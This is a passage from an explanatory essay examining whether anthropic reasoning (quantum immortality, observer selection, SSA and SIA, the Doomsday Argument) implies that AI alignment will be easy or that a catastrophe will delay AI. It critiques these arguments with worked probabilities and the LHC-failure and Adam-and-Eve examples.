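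The paper makes its own case for immortalism with a story in which society has relied for more than twenty years on reactors that, according to the best physics, should set off vacuum decay within minutes. Everybody is still alive, and scientists agree that this is because only the lucky branches have survivors. The mortalists are terrified at first, but nobody can stay terrified for decades, and eventually most people become immortalists. The paper takes this as a sign that immortalism fits better with what people care about, but it could equally be a sign that people get used to danger. The characters have also already survived for twenty years, while nearly all the branches that led away from the first reactor have no survivors.

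The paper also limits its claims to deaths that come without warning or delay. Vacuum decay would kill that way, but an AI disaster might take days or years, long enough for people on the doomed branches to see it coming. They would then be observers in a losing history, which the reply said could not happen. In a dialogue by Leake, one character hopes that quantum immortality will save everyone, and another answers that it can explain how they got here but can't help them save the future.

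### A guess at a digit of π

Miller and Turchin test the idea of immortality with a case where it seems to reveal a mathematical fact. Before going to sleep, a man guesses the tenth digit of π, which he doesn't know. During the night, a device flips seven coins whose results depend on quantum events. He wakes up if his guess was right or all seven coins land heads, and otherwise he dies in his sleep. His guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the chance of seven heads is 1 in 128. If he is certain he will wake up, what should he expect the reason to be?

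Suppose 1,280 such sleepers each guess a separate unknown digit. On average, 128 guess correctly and live. Of the 1,152 who guess wrongly, an average of nine survive because all seven coins land heads. Of these 137 survivors, 128 guessed correctly, so a survivor picked at random has a probability of 128/137, or about 0.93, of having guessed the digit.

Following each sleeper forward gives a different answer. If quantum immortality is true, even the 1,152 who guessed wrongly each have a branch on which the coins all land heads, and they will wake up there. All 1,280 sleepers can count on waking, so waking gives them no evidence about the digit. The probability that a given sleeper guessed correctly stays at 0.1, and nine in ten sleepers should expect seven heads.

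For someone who doesn't believe in immortality, there is no puzzle. The guess is right with probability 0.1 beforehand and about 0.93 if the man wakes. He wakes with probability 137/1,280, or about 0.107, and if he dies the guess was certainly wrong. The balance from the alignment example therefore holds again:

0.934 × 0.107 + 0 × 0.893 = 0.1.

The paradox appears only when he gives survival a probability of 1. Conditioning on something that is already certain can't change any other probability, so he must give the same answer before and after sleeping. He can say 0.93 both times or 0.1 both times, but both answers have unwelcome consequences.

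Miller and Turchin list three responses for a believer in quantum immortality. He can give up on estimating these probabilities, or ignore quantum immortality when he estimates them. He can accept that immortality lets him predict a digit of π. Or he can adopt their idea of a future anthropic shadow and look for signs of his survival in present events. They think the third response deserves serious consideration because the other two are so unsatisfactory, although they can't say how future measure would influence the present.

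One commenter proposes two tests. In the first, the sleepers look up their digits before going to bed, and 10% of them find that they guessed correctly, which counts against biting the bullet. In the second, other people check the guesses of everybody who wakes, and about 93% turn out to be right. This result is a problem for anyone who sticks to 0.1 after waking, because they would bet on having guessed wrongly and would usually lose.

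The ordinary answer passes both tests and requires only that the man not be certain of waking. One defence of that certainty, made in the comments, is that giving it up means accepting an alternative such as a finite universe without many worlds, a destructible soul, or a decision theory designed to avoid the problem. Mortalists instead accept that a surviving copy exists but deny that this makes survival certain. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that this commits them to a contested view of personal identity or of rational values. Even so, those commitments seem easier to accept than the conclusion that someone could learn digits of π by going to sleep.

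Following each sleeper also makes probability depend on how the copies were made. If a machine makes ten copies of someone at once, each copy might have a 1 in 10 chance of being that person. If it makes them one after another, each from the last, Miller and Turchin calculate that the final copy's chance is only 1 in 1,024. An outsider who met the finished copies might be unable to tell which method the machine had used. One commenter sees nothing wrong with this dependence, since probabilities often depend on how a situation came about. If a coin decides whether a ball comes from a bag with one red ball or a bag with a thousand blue ones, red still has a probability of one half.

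### Luck differs between branches, but alignment may not

The tenth digit of π is the same on every branch, while the coins land differently on different ones. Under quantum immortality, a sleeper can therefore count on a branch with seven heads, but not on one where the digit is different. Miller and Turchin apply this distinction to AI. Someone who fears superintelligence might survive because the fear was mistaken, say with probability 0.1, or because humanity was extremely lucky, with probability 1/128. They treat whether the fear is mistaken as fixed across branches, like the digit, and humanity's luck as varying, like the coins.

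This changes what a believer in immortality should conclude from the easy-or-hard example. Suppose that if alignment is hard, the surviving 10% consists of branches on which the builders happened to get everything right. The believer then has successors whether alignment is easy or hard. If they follow each path forward, survival is certain in both cases, so expecting to survive gives them no reason to raise the probability that alignment is easy above 0.5. To reach 0.9, they would have to pool the survivors from both cases, which is also how the sleeper can predict π.

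Even the promise of survival depends on what the 10% means. It might describe a real spread of outcomes across branches, or only ignorance about facts that are already fixed, such as whether a particular training method works. If the method fails because of how learning systems work, it probably fails on nearly every branch, and there may be no nearby branch where it works. Similarly, a guess about π can have a 10% chance of being right, given what we know, without being right on 10% of branches, because π is the same on all of them.

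A big world complicates the comparison. Miller and Turchin point out that distant regions may contain very similar sleepers who face a different digit, so some of them will have guessed correctly. But if the difficulty of alignment is a general fact about intelligence, every civilisation would face the same difficulty. They therefore regard the inference from immortality to easy alignment as a much stronger claim than the future anthropic shadow, which concerns local luck, such as a war over Taiwan that slows AI by cutting off the supply of chips.

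Miller and Turchin acknowledge that wars and chip shortages also differ from the sleeper's coins. The coins have not landed when the man goes to sleep, but a shortage may already have begun. People can check the news for one, and whatever they find will be equally true for everyone on their branch, including those whose later branches end in disaster.

### Solving hard problems by surviving

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took this reasoning much further in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). Some problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. One example is finding a combination of true and false values for the n variables in a logical formula that makes the whole formula true. Checking one combination is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 variables. This problem is *NP-complete*. A fast method for any NP-complete problem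 would give a fast method for thousands of others, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

If people may condition on their own survival, however, there is a fast method. The machine picks a combination at random and kills the user if the combination is wrong, so any user who survives will see a solution. Aaronson named this "anthropic computing", meaning any computation whose output can affect the probability that the user exists.

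The machine can also show that a formula has no solution. Aaronson lets it do nothing with probability 2⁻²ⁿ for a formula with n variables. If the formula has 20 variables and one solution, the machine finds the solution about once in a million runs and does nothing about once in a trillion runs. So a user who survives and sees that the machine did nothing has evidence, by a factor of about a million, that the formula has no solution.

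Because the conclusion is absurd, Aaronson proposes treating the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the rule against sending signals faster than light. This would mean that nobody may condition on their own existence in arbitrary ways. In *Computational Complexity and the Anthropic Principle*, Aaronson (2006) still accepts some anthropic explanations, such as that the Earth is neither much closer to the Sun nor much farther away because life is unlikely to arise where it is far too hot or too cold. He also describes a machine that kills nobody but makes an enormous number of copies of the user if the guess is right. The user should then supposedly expect to be one of the copies, so the problem isn't confined to reasoning about death.

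This does not strictly refute the reply that nobody can expect their own absence. An immortalist can accept that the surviving user sees a solution, because such a branch exists under the many-worlds interpretation. This is consistent with quantum mechanics, and to an outside observer the machine looks like a very poor gamble. Aaronson's principle rules out the survivor's observation only if it covers what a lucky survivor experiences, and an immortalist will deny that it does. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are hard, so the conflict is between a well-supported conjecture and a disputed view of what to expect.

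In the π case, the immortalist could avoid predicting the digit by following each sleeper forward, because each guess was fixed before the branches divided. That does not work for Aaronson's machine, because its guess varies between branches. If a solution exists, the user survives almost only on paths where the machine guessed it, so following paths and pooling survivors give the same result. An immortalist of either kind therefore has to accept that a person can solve practically any problem with a checkable answer by risking death.

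Baumann and Rolandi (2026), in *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP*, extend the machine to all observers in the universe. The paper, dated 1 April, is a joke, but its version is closer to the AI case than the original. Bystanders almost always see the user die when only that user is at risk. Putting everyone at risk leaves no bystanders, and the survivors all agree that hard problems are easy. The difficulty has moved "from runtime to body count", as Baumann and Rolandi put it, because everyone dies in 2ⁿ − 1 branches.

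A civilisation that survived superintelligence in this way might likewise agree that alignment had been easy. People living before the outcome could learn nothing from that agreement about how many other branches had failed.

The reasoning looks even worse as a guide to action. Aaronson notes in *PHYS771 Lecture 17* that most people do not accept a rule that lets them condition on staying alive. Someone following it could jump off a building and consider only the futures with a trampoline below. A comment on Miller and Turchin's post describes an agent who accepts any small payment to risk death on a quantum coin toss, since it expects to experience only the tosses it wins. After enough tosses, the agent is dead in almost every branch. A reply agrees that this is a bad policy to recommend, but suggests that survivors would not face an emptied world if a whole civilisation took the risk together.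 Many more people would then die in the other branches.

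## Which surviving futures the argument favours and what it predicts

Knowing that humanity will survive would not tell people what will save them. Step 1 of the argument assumes that only an aligned superintelligence can. This is easy to doubt, because there are several other futures in which people are still alive after superintelligence becomes possible.

### Surviving without alignment

Governments could ban the development of more powerful AI and keep the ban for centuries. The ban would have to bind every country that might gain by cheating, and any later generation could lift it, but people would be alive in the meantime. A war or an economic collapse could have a similar effect by accident if it destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. This would usually only delay more powerful AI, because survivors who rebuilt would eventually face the same technology again.

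AI research might also stall without anyone intending it. Recent progress makes a stall look less likely than it once did, but there could still be a barrier short of superintelligence. Or a misaligned superintelligence might let people live, perhaps because it suspects it is in a simulation or wants some humans to study or bargain with. "Survival" covers all these cases, including those in which the survivors are miserable.

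Some invented probabilities show how much the other routes matter:

| Future | Probability now | Probability given survival |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence | 0.10 | 25% |
| Lasting halt to AI | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| War or collapse that delays AI | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| AI stalls | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| Misaligned AI spares people | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| Extinction | 0.60 | 0% |

Humanity survives with probability 0.40, of which alignment accounts for 0.10. Conditioning on survival therefore raises the probability of alignment from 0.10 to 0.25, but it raises the probability of every other way of surviving by the same factor. Alignment would be certain given survival only if the other four routes had zero probability, and nothing in the theory of observers implies that.

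The extinction row includes two stranger futures. If quantum immortality is true, one person keeps surviving, but humanity need not. A believer might therefore expect to end up alone among machines that keep failing to kill them. A commenter on Miller and Turchin's post says the idea actually predicts this, because the effect would begin only at the moment of death, turning each attempt into a near miss. The commenter fears that this could mean endless torment. A rule that counts observers gives almost no weight to a future with one survivor, because it has hardly any observers.

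The other possibility is that AIs are observers. If a misaligned superintelligence is conscious, or runs many programs that are, there could still be many observers after the last human dies. Suppose this is true of half the probability in the extinction row. Futures with observers of some kind then have a total probability of 0.70, and the aligned superintelligence's share falls from 25% to about 14%. Defenders of the survival argument can avoid this by limiting the reference class to humans, but they then need a reason to exclude other minds that can also wonder about their place in history.

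### How long humanity has to last

The case for step 1 improves if survival means lasting a very long time. Suppose the four other routes each carry a 20% risk of extinction per century, while an aligned superintelligence removes all further risk. After one century, the other routes have shrunk from 0.30 to 0.24, and alignment's share of the surviving futures is 29%. After ten centuries the other routes are down to

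0.30 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.032,

so alignment's share is 0.10 / 0.132, or about 76%. After twenty centuries it is about 97%. Someone who thinks that only an aligned superintelligence can make humanity safe for good may be imagining survivors in the very distant future, and for them the claim could be nearly right.

The result depends on the danger never going away. If the 20% risk per century lasted for only two centuries, the probability of surviving by the other routes would level off at 0.192, and alignment's share would stop at about 34%. A small risk under the aligned superintelligence matters less. A risk of 2% per century would reduce alignment's share after ten centuries from 76% to about 72%.

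So a historian living a thousand years after superintelligence became possible could reasonably put the probability of an aligned superintelligence at 76%. For people alive today, who have survived zero centuries of the danger, the probability is still 10%.

Turchin concedes something close to this in the comments on his post with Miller. A reader asks why belief in immortality shouldn't make him expect easy alignment, as an ordinary update would. Turchin replies that people normally have to update again because the helpful technology doesn't exist yet, and that this second update cancels the first. To avoid the cancellation, he proposes that people are sampled from whole timelines instead of moments, so that a person is more likely to be on a timeline with a populous future, wherever they are along it. This proposal depends on how much weight populous futures deserve.

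### War over Taiwan as good news

The future anthropic shadow is the idea that a saving future might leave traces in the present if it could influence which present we find ourselves in. Miller and Turchin's main example is a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They quote a tweet that lists such a war with pandemic supply problems and the graphics chip shortage caused by cryptocurrency miners. All three make computing power scarce, and according to the tweet, people are more likely to see them in histories that AI does not end.

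Such local luck is the weak form of the prediction. The strong form, that alignment is easy everywhere or that AI has built-in limits, could also leave traces, which Miller and Turchin call a "logical" anthropic shadow. For example, AI research might produce diminishing returns, or an alignment method might work better than anybody expected.

Karlin's May 2025 essay uses the weak form to make a dated forecast. He starts from his premise about observer-rich futures and adds that dangerous AI is coming soon and that alignment is hard, so something other than alignment must save those futures. He concludes that people should take seriously the possibility that by the early 2030s there will be a "Rollback", a catastrophe that kills many people but not everyone and sets AI back by years or decades.

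Karlin thinks it would most likely take one of two forms. A war between the United States and China would cut off Taiwan's chips and break up the international supply chains behind them. Alternatively, terrorists might release an engineered disease that people blame on AI, and the horror could produce a worldwide taboo against the technology, whether or not the blame was fair.

He estimates that a conventional war might delay AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades. He also says that a conventional war would cause a much shorter delay once AI systems could speed up AI research. A commenter on the essay objects that five years is far too short for the argument. If the future counts because it contains many moments of experience, the delay has to add a lot of them. Five more years for eight billion people is 40 billion years of life, while the commenter's suggested delay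 of 1,000 years at roughly today's level of civilisation would give 8 trillion. The commenter suggests that constant drone warfare could cause such a delay, because drones would destroy every large computing centre and chip factory while people could go on building drones in small workshops.

Karlin could answer that a short delay gives people time to solve alignment, and that the populous future comes afterwards. But he expects conspiratorial politics in the aftermath of his Rollback, fears that the delay will be wasted, and doubts that anyone will do much alignment work. The Rollback therefore postpones the problem without clearly improving the chance of solving it.

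Conditioning on survival can also raise the probability of a war only so far, because the probability of an event given survival can't exceed its ordinary probability divided by the probability of survival. With the table's survival probability of 0.40, the increase is at most a factor of 2.5. Karlin cites a 13% forecast from Metaculus, a forecasting site, for a war between the United States and China before 2035. Even if every such war saved humanity, the probability given survival would be at most 32.5%. For someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival, the maximum factor is 20, so only people who are already very pessimistic can get a dramatic increase. Karlin gets his result by assuming that AI won't stall and that alignment won't be easy, which sets the two largest surviving rows of the table to zero.

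### A machine that refused to start

People had already applied this kind of reasoning to a particle accelerator. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European physics laboratory CERN, circulated its first beams in September 2008 and broke down the same month. Some people joked that a working machine would have destroyed the Earth, so people survived only in worlds where it failed. According to a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already suggested in 1988 that an accelerator that kept failing to start might be a sign of something like quantum suicide.

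Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked how often the machine would have to fail before people took the idea seriously. One commenter, Z. M. Davis, started with odds of a billion to one against the LHC being deadly. Davis assumed that survivors would be certain to see a deadly machine fail, while a safe one would fail one time in five for ordinary reasons. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a deadly machine by five, and thirteen failures bring them to about even. The Practical Ethics post made a similar calculation with different assumptions and arrived at thirty failures.

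Both calculations allow for ordinary breakdowns, but Davis's leaves out the worlds that end. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds with a safe LHC and 1,000 with a deadly one, and the machine fails one time in five in both groups. People see a failure in 200 worlds of each group, and the other 800 deadly worlds are destroyed. A person who sees the machine fail is equally likely to be in either group, so the failure is no evidence about the danger. A long run of failures would be better evidence of a bad design or a saboteur. Davis's factor of five is right only in the special setting that the anthropic shadow also requires.

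In another comment, Allan Crossman pointed out that the LHC wasn't yet due to produce collisions, so even a deadly machine would not yet have destroyed any worlds, and the breakdown couldn't be a selection effect. A chip shortage today couldn't be one either, because no superintelligence has yet removed the histories without a shortage. Another commenter asked whether nobody having built a superhuman AI implied that building one would wipe out humanity, and Carl Shulman replied only "No."

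A commenter called Yvain used an example to explain why later selection can't change what people see beforehand. In the example, CERN promises to fire a deadly collider one week after any major terrorist attack. Terrorists strike on 1 January in one of ten branches of the world. On 2 January the people on that branch are alive and know about the attack, just as they would without the promise. The collider kills them a week after the attack, but this doesn't make the other nine branches any more peaceful. In the same way, if superintelligence later destroys most of the histories in which there is no war over Taiwan, people living before then will still have seen war and peace at their ordinary frequencies.

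The physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya had a different theory, in which no worlds end and the future affects the past. Their paper *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider* (2007) proposed that CERN draw a card to decide whether to restrict the LHC or even close it. The follow-up, *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal* (2008), sets out the model behind the test. In this model, each possible history of the universe has a probability proportional to e^(−2S), where S is a quantity that adds up over the whole history, including its future. Nielsen and Ninomiya suspected that the Higgs particles the LHC was built to find would raise S. Histories with machines that make many of these particles would then be very unlikely, and apparent coincidences would tend to stop such machines.

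Nielsen and Ninomiya's one piece of evidence, which they called weak, was that the United States Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have made many Higgs particles, after workers had dug a quarter of its tunnel. Congress could have had other reasons for cancelling it. But if somebody drew a card saying "close the LHC" when the chance of drawing it was one in ten million, politics couldn't explain the result. Nielsen and Ninomiya also thought a card would be a gentler way for the effect to appear than a natural disaster. They said their model was most likely wrong, and spent much of the paper on how to keep the test from harming other research. Silagadze (2010), in *LHC card games*, replied half in jest that backward causation made sense in some models, but hoped the pair would use their talents "to bring about some more interesting future".

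The LHC then worked. CERN dates its first proton collisions to 2009 and the announcement of the Higgs particle to July 2012. By the end of its last run, in June 2026, it had delivered 54 million billion proton collisions to each of its two largest experiments, according to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*. This record rules out the idea that the LHC's ordinary collisions destroy the world. It is weaker evidence against Nielsen and Ninomiya, who expected trouble to begin at some output above that of the Tevatron, an older accelerator that ran normally, and below that of the cancelled American machine. A defender could still place the threshold above whatever the LHC has produced. CERN has now switched the machine off until 2030, but this is for a planned upgrade that will give it up to ten times the luminosity of its original design.

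### What would count against the AI version

Observers of the LHC had a definite event to watch for. The AI predictions are less specific, and together they fit almost any history in which people survive. A war that slows AI would support the weak form. If there is no war, but research slows or alignment goes well, that would support the strong form, and Miller and Turchin say that both kinds of shadow may operate at once. Karlin also expects "increasingly weird and unlikely events" as superintelligence approaches, but almost any decade would probably fit that description.

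Karlin's version is useful because it gives a date. If the mid-2030s arrive without a Rollback, while AI has gone on improving, at least one of his assumptions is wrong. He suggests that the sampling rule may be invalid, AI may align itself, or dangerous AI may be much further off than he thought. Only the first would count against the survival argument as a whole, and the absence of a Rollback wouldn't show which assumption had failed.

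Even a war between the United States and China would be weak evidence for the future anthropic shadow, because ordinary politics already makes one fairly likely. Karlin puts the ordinary risk of such a war by 2050 at between 10% and 50%. Suppose it is 30%, and that the shadow, if real, raises it to 75%, the most that a survival probability of 0.40 allows. Someone who gives the shadow a 1% chance of being real should move to about 2.5% if the war happens, and to about 0.4% if it doesn't. Karlin lists reasons China might act in these years, including its growing naval strength around Taiwan, its reduced dependence on exports, and American hostility to its technology industry. He treats AI's dependence on chips from such a contested island as an extraordinary coincidence, but his own history of the industry describes businessmen and a Taiwanese minister who wanted America to have a reason to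 keep protecting the island.

The evidence so far doesn't favour the weak form. Miller and Turchin admitted they assumed a chip shortage only for the sake of argument, since Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, seemed about to produce three million of its H100 processors in 2024. Karlin's essay quotes a betting market that gave a 12% chance of China invading Taiwan before the end of 2025, but no invasion happened in that time. Rising chip output and growing investment in AI are what we should expect if nothing is protecting this history, although they don't rule out a later catastrophe.

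An event in June 2026 looked more like the sort of interruption the theory predicts. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to an opinion piece in The Spectator, *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer*, the company could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it took both models offline. But the order cited national security powers, and a government's worry about foreigners using a powerful system is enough to explain why it would restrict access. The order also applied to existing models, which is different from preventing anyone from building the next one. A laboratory that pauses training after a security failure is equally weak evidence for the theory,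 because the failure explains the pause.

A random draw could remove the ordinary causes here too. Governments might agree to halt all large AI projects if a number with odds of one in ten million came up, and politics would not affect whether it did. Yet even someone certain that humanity would survive shouldn't expect to see that number. With the probabilities in the table, its chance given survival is at most 2.5 in ten million, because humanity survives in some other way in nearly all the histories where it survives. The number would be likely given survival only if every other route to survival, including alignment, were less probable than the draw.

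## Whether futures with more observers are more likely to be ours

A future that an aligned superintelligence saves could hold far more people than have lived so far. Karlin assumes that this larger population makes such a future more likely to be ours, and Turchin's proposal to sample whole timelines relies on a similar idea.

Suppose 100 people live before superintelligence arrives. In the doomed history, nobody lives afterwards. In the saved history, another 9,900 people do, which makes 10,000 in all. Each history has a prior probability of 0.5. One of the first 100 people knows she lives before superintelligence and wonders how likely it is that her history is the saved one.

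### Three calculations

Under SIA, she can begin by setting her date aside and considering only that she exists. The saved history has 100 times as many people, so it gets 100 times as much weight:

0.5 × 10,000 / (0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 100) = 5,000 / 5,050 ≈ 0.99.

The survival argument needs this figure, but it is right only for somebody who has no idea when she lives. Everyone in the doomed history is early, compared with one person in 100 in the saved history. Once she takes her date into account, the saved history's weight drops from 5,000 to 50, while the doomed history's weight stays at 50:

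50 / (50 + 50) = 0.5.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, calls this pattern "inflate-and-claw-back" and prefers a shorter way to reach the same answer. Under SIA, a person need only count the observers who have the same evidence as her. If the 100 early people share her evidence, each history contains 100 such observers, so the probability stays at 0.5.

Under SSA, a history gains nothing from having more people in it, so the probability is 0.5 before she considers her date. If the reference class contains everybody, being early then counts heavily against the saved history:

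0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.005 / 0.505 ≈ 0.01.

This is the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, credits the idea to Carter and says that Richard Gott and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, gives a version with more realistic numbers, in which about 60 billion humans have lived so far and the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. An optimist who starts by giving the smaller total a probability of 5% would raise it to 98%, because being roughly the 60 billionth human is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion.

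The remaining option is SSA with only early people in the reference class. She is then certain to find herself early in either history, so being early is no evidence for either one and her credence stays at 0.5.

So the answer is 0.5, 0.01 or 0.5, depending on the class, and none is higher than the probability she started with. Under SSA, no other class that includes the early people would raise it, because adding later people can only shrink the early people's share of the saved history. Adding a million aliens to both histories reduces the later humans' effect, but only brings the probability back up to about 0.498.

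A bigger future doesn't help either. If the saved history held a million people, SIA would give that history a probability of 0.9999 for somebody who didn't know her date, but still 0.5 for somebody who knew she was early. SSA with everyone in the reference class would give 0.0001 for somebody who knew she was early. Karlin relies on a form of SSA, under which the size of the saved future is a reason to expect not to reach it.

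### Why being early might matter

Bostrom argues that she should go on treating herself as a random person even after she learns her date, using the example of a prison with 100 cells. A machine creates a prisoner in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates a prisoner in each of the other 99 cells, and if it lands tails, the machine stops. Under SSA, a prisoner who doesn't know her cell number should give heads a probability of one half. If she then learns that she is in cell 1, she should lower it to 1/101, because she was certain to be there given tails but had only a 1 in 100 chance of being there given heads.

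Bostrom compares her to a ball drawn from an urn that contains either ball 1 alone or balls 1 to 100. The ball's number is useful evidence about the urn's contents because the draw was random, and reading the number doesn't make the draw any less random.

Nobody drew the prisoner from a collection of possible prisoners, the way somebody drew the ball. Bostrom accepts this, but says SSA is a rule for assigning probabilities and needs no "time-traveling stork" that delivers babies to random dates. Carlsmith asks why such a rule would lead to true beliefs if nothing in the world works that way.

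Bostrom's answer comes partly from cosmology. In a large enough universe, somebody somewhere makes every possible observation, including wildly wrong measurements of the strength of gravity, so the fact that someone has made a given measurement can't count against any theory. Scientists need to ask what share of observers would see what we see if the theory were true. SSA treats that share as the probability that we would see it.

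A person who accepts this can avoid the Doomsday Argument by leaving later people out of the reference class. Bostrom's later work does roughly this, letting the class depend on what the observer knows. According to *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, he thinks the choice of class may always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior.

Carlsmith argues that such a narrow reference class also prevents ordinary learning. Suppose God creates a million people and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, everyone gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, one person gets a red jacket and the rest get blue ones. Someone who sees she has a red jacket should be almost certain that the coin landed heads. But if her reference class contains only people who know they have red jackets, everyone in it has a red jacket either way, so her probability for heads stays at one half. Bostrom doesn't want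 that result either. The dispute matters a great deal for the Doomsday Argument, but for the survival argument it only affects whether the probability is 0.01 or 0.5.

To get above 0.5, a defender has to count observer-moments instead of people, sample whole timelines, or claim that many later minds share the evidence that people have today, as the inhabitants of ancestor simulations might.

### Counting moments instead of people

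An aligned superintelligence might greatly extend people's lives, so counting moments could seem to favour the saved history even more strongly. Suppose each early person lives 40 years before the outcome. They then die in the doomed history, but in the saved history they live to 1,000, as does everyone born later.

If we pick a year at random from everything that might happen to one early person, it probably belongs to the saved history:

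0.5 × 1,000 / (0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 40) ≈ 0.96.

But she knows that the outcome hasn't arrived, so this year isn't a random one from her possible life. It must be one of the first 40, which are the same in both histories. Similarly, at a random moment of waiting, Sandberg's supermarket shopper should bet that she is in the slow queue, but the odds are even when she has just joined.

Under SSA, counting moments lowers the probability of being saved from about 1% to about 0.04%. The saved history contains ten million years of experience, of which only 4,000 come before the outcome, a share of 0.0004. In the doomed history, that share is 1. The forum post *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* makes the general point that the argument becomes "much sharper" when people treat their observations, and not just themselves, as random draws.

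Counting moments also removes a loophole in the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom points out that an argument about the total number of people doesn't strictly predict an early end, because humanity could last a very long time with a small population. A thousand people who each lived a million years would barely change the number of people, but would add a billion years of experience.

SIA again gives 0.5. It first favours the saved history by 2,500 to 1, the ratio of ten million years to 4,000, but the knowledge that it is still early cancels this exactly.

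### Drawing whole timelines

Turchin's proposal is meant to prevent that cancellation. He explains it with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the first waking.

When Sleeping Beauty wakes, SIA applied to moments gives tails a probability of two thirds, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out one of the tails wakings, and the probability of tails returns to one half. Turchin points to a different view, on which she should keep the probability at two thirds even after learning the day. He reasons that the two tails wakings aren't independent, since both happen if either does. If the same is true of whole timelines, the early person in the example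 with 10,000 people keeps her probability of 0.99 even though she knows her date.

This is the first rule that gives the answer the survival argument requires, but people who follow it are wrong too often. Suppose Beauty's experiment is run 1,000 times, so that about 500 of the Mondays follow heads and 500 follow tails. On each Monday, someone tells her the day and offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she gives tails a probability of two thirds, she would be willing to pay 66p for each ticket. Over all 1,000 runs, she would spend £660 and win about £500.

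If there are 1,000 worlds with 100 early observers each, and half the worlds are saved and half doomed, then 50,000 early observers live in saved worlds and 50,000 in doomed ones. If they are all 99% confident that their own world is saved, half of them are wrong.

The lack of independence between the wakings doesn't justify ignoring the date. Carlsmith describes a variant by the philosopher Cian Dorr in which Beauty wakes on both days whatever the coin does, but a bell rings an hour after she wakes if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When she first wakes, each combination of day and coin has a probability of one quarter. If no bell rings, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, which leaves three possibilities at one third each. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can also rule out the combination of tails and Tuesday, which leaves heads and tails at one half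 each. The two tails wakings are as closely linked as in the original problem, but she can still rule one out when she knows it isn't happening now.

A defender could draw in two stages, first choosing a timeline in proportion to its population and then choosing a random person on it. This is equivalent to choosing a random person from all the possible people, so it gives the SIA answer of 0.5. The answer stays at 0.99 only if the 9,900 later people count in favour of the saved timeline even though the person drawn can't be any of them. Turchin writes that future measure might "somehow" propagate back in time. A physical process that did this would be a reason to expect a populous future, but he doesn't say what the process would be.

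### Adam's deer

Another odd consequence of any rule that connects today's probabilities with the number of people in the future is that people's plans about future populations appear to influence unrelated events.

Bostrom illustrates this with Adam and Eve, the only people so far, who know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in 10,000. If none comes, suppose there will be two billion people in all, and Adam and Eve will have been the first two, a position that SSA treats as having a probability of one in a billion. If the deer comes and they remain childless, being among the first two is certain. The odds in favour of the deer are therefore about

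1/10,000 to 1/1,000,000,000 = 100,000 to 1.

By this reasoning, Adam can expect a deer to come to him without hunting. He can repeat this on later mornings, but he has to promise more descendants each time. Bostrom estimates that getting ten deer on ten mornings would require about 10⁴⁰ descendants.

Bostrom replies that SSA gives Adam a reason to *expect* the deer, but it doesn't follow that the deer will come. An outsider who knew everything Adam knows about the world, but was not in his reference class, would still put the chance at one in 10,000. If Adam had tried this, he would almost certainly have gone hungry. His plan would be a sign of a deer without causing one to appear, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. Adam would be reasoning well but reaching a false conclusion, because he is in the extraordinary position of being one of the first two people. Bostrom argues that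 we shouldn't judge a rule by its results for the unluckiest people who use it. In a prison with 90 blue cells and ten red ones, prisoners are right to bet that their own cell is blue, even though ten of them will lose.

This may save SSA from implying magic, but it does little to justify using SSA to forecast humanity's fate. If the future is large, everyone alive now is also near the beginning and will be among the people SSA misleads.

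Adam's story involves a first couple who never existed, so Bostrom adds a case that could actually happen. In 2100 a very stable world government, UN++, learns that a series of nearby gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90% chance of happening. The government resolves that for every burst that does happen, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some large factor. With a single burst and a factor of 1,000, the chance of the burst falls from 90% to

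0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.009,

or a little under 1%, for people who accept SSA.

Bostrom denies that this gives humanity power over the stars. We could perhaps set up such a government, and if we did, we would have reason to expect the bursts not to happen. But being able to adopt the plan doesn't mean it would work. He adds that someone who accepts SSA should think it astronomically unlikely that humanity will ever carry out such a plan. Whether the government should adopt it depends on decision theory. Under theories that evaluate an action by what it is evidence for, the government should adopt the plan if the bursts were bad enough. Under theories that evaluate an action by its effects, it generally shouldn't, unless it already believed that its decisions could influence the bursts.

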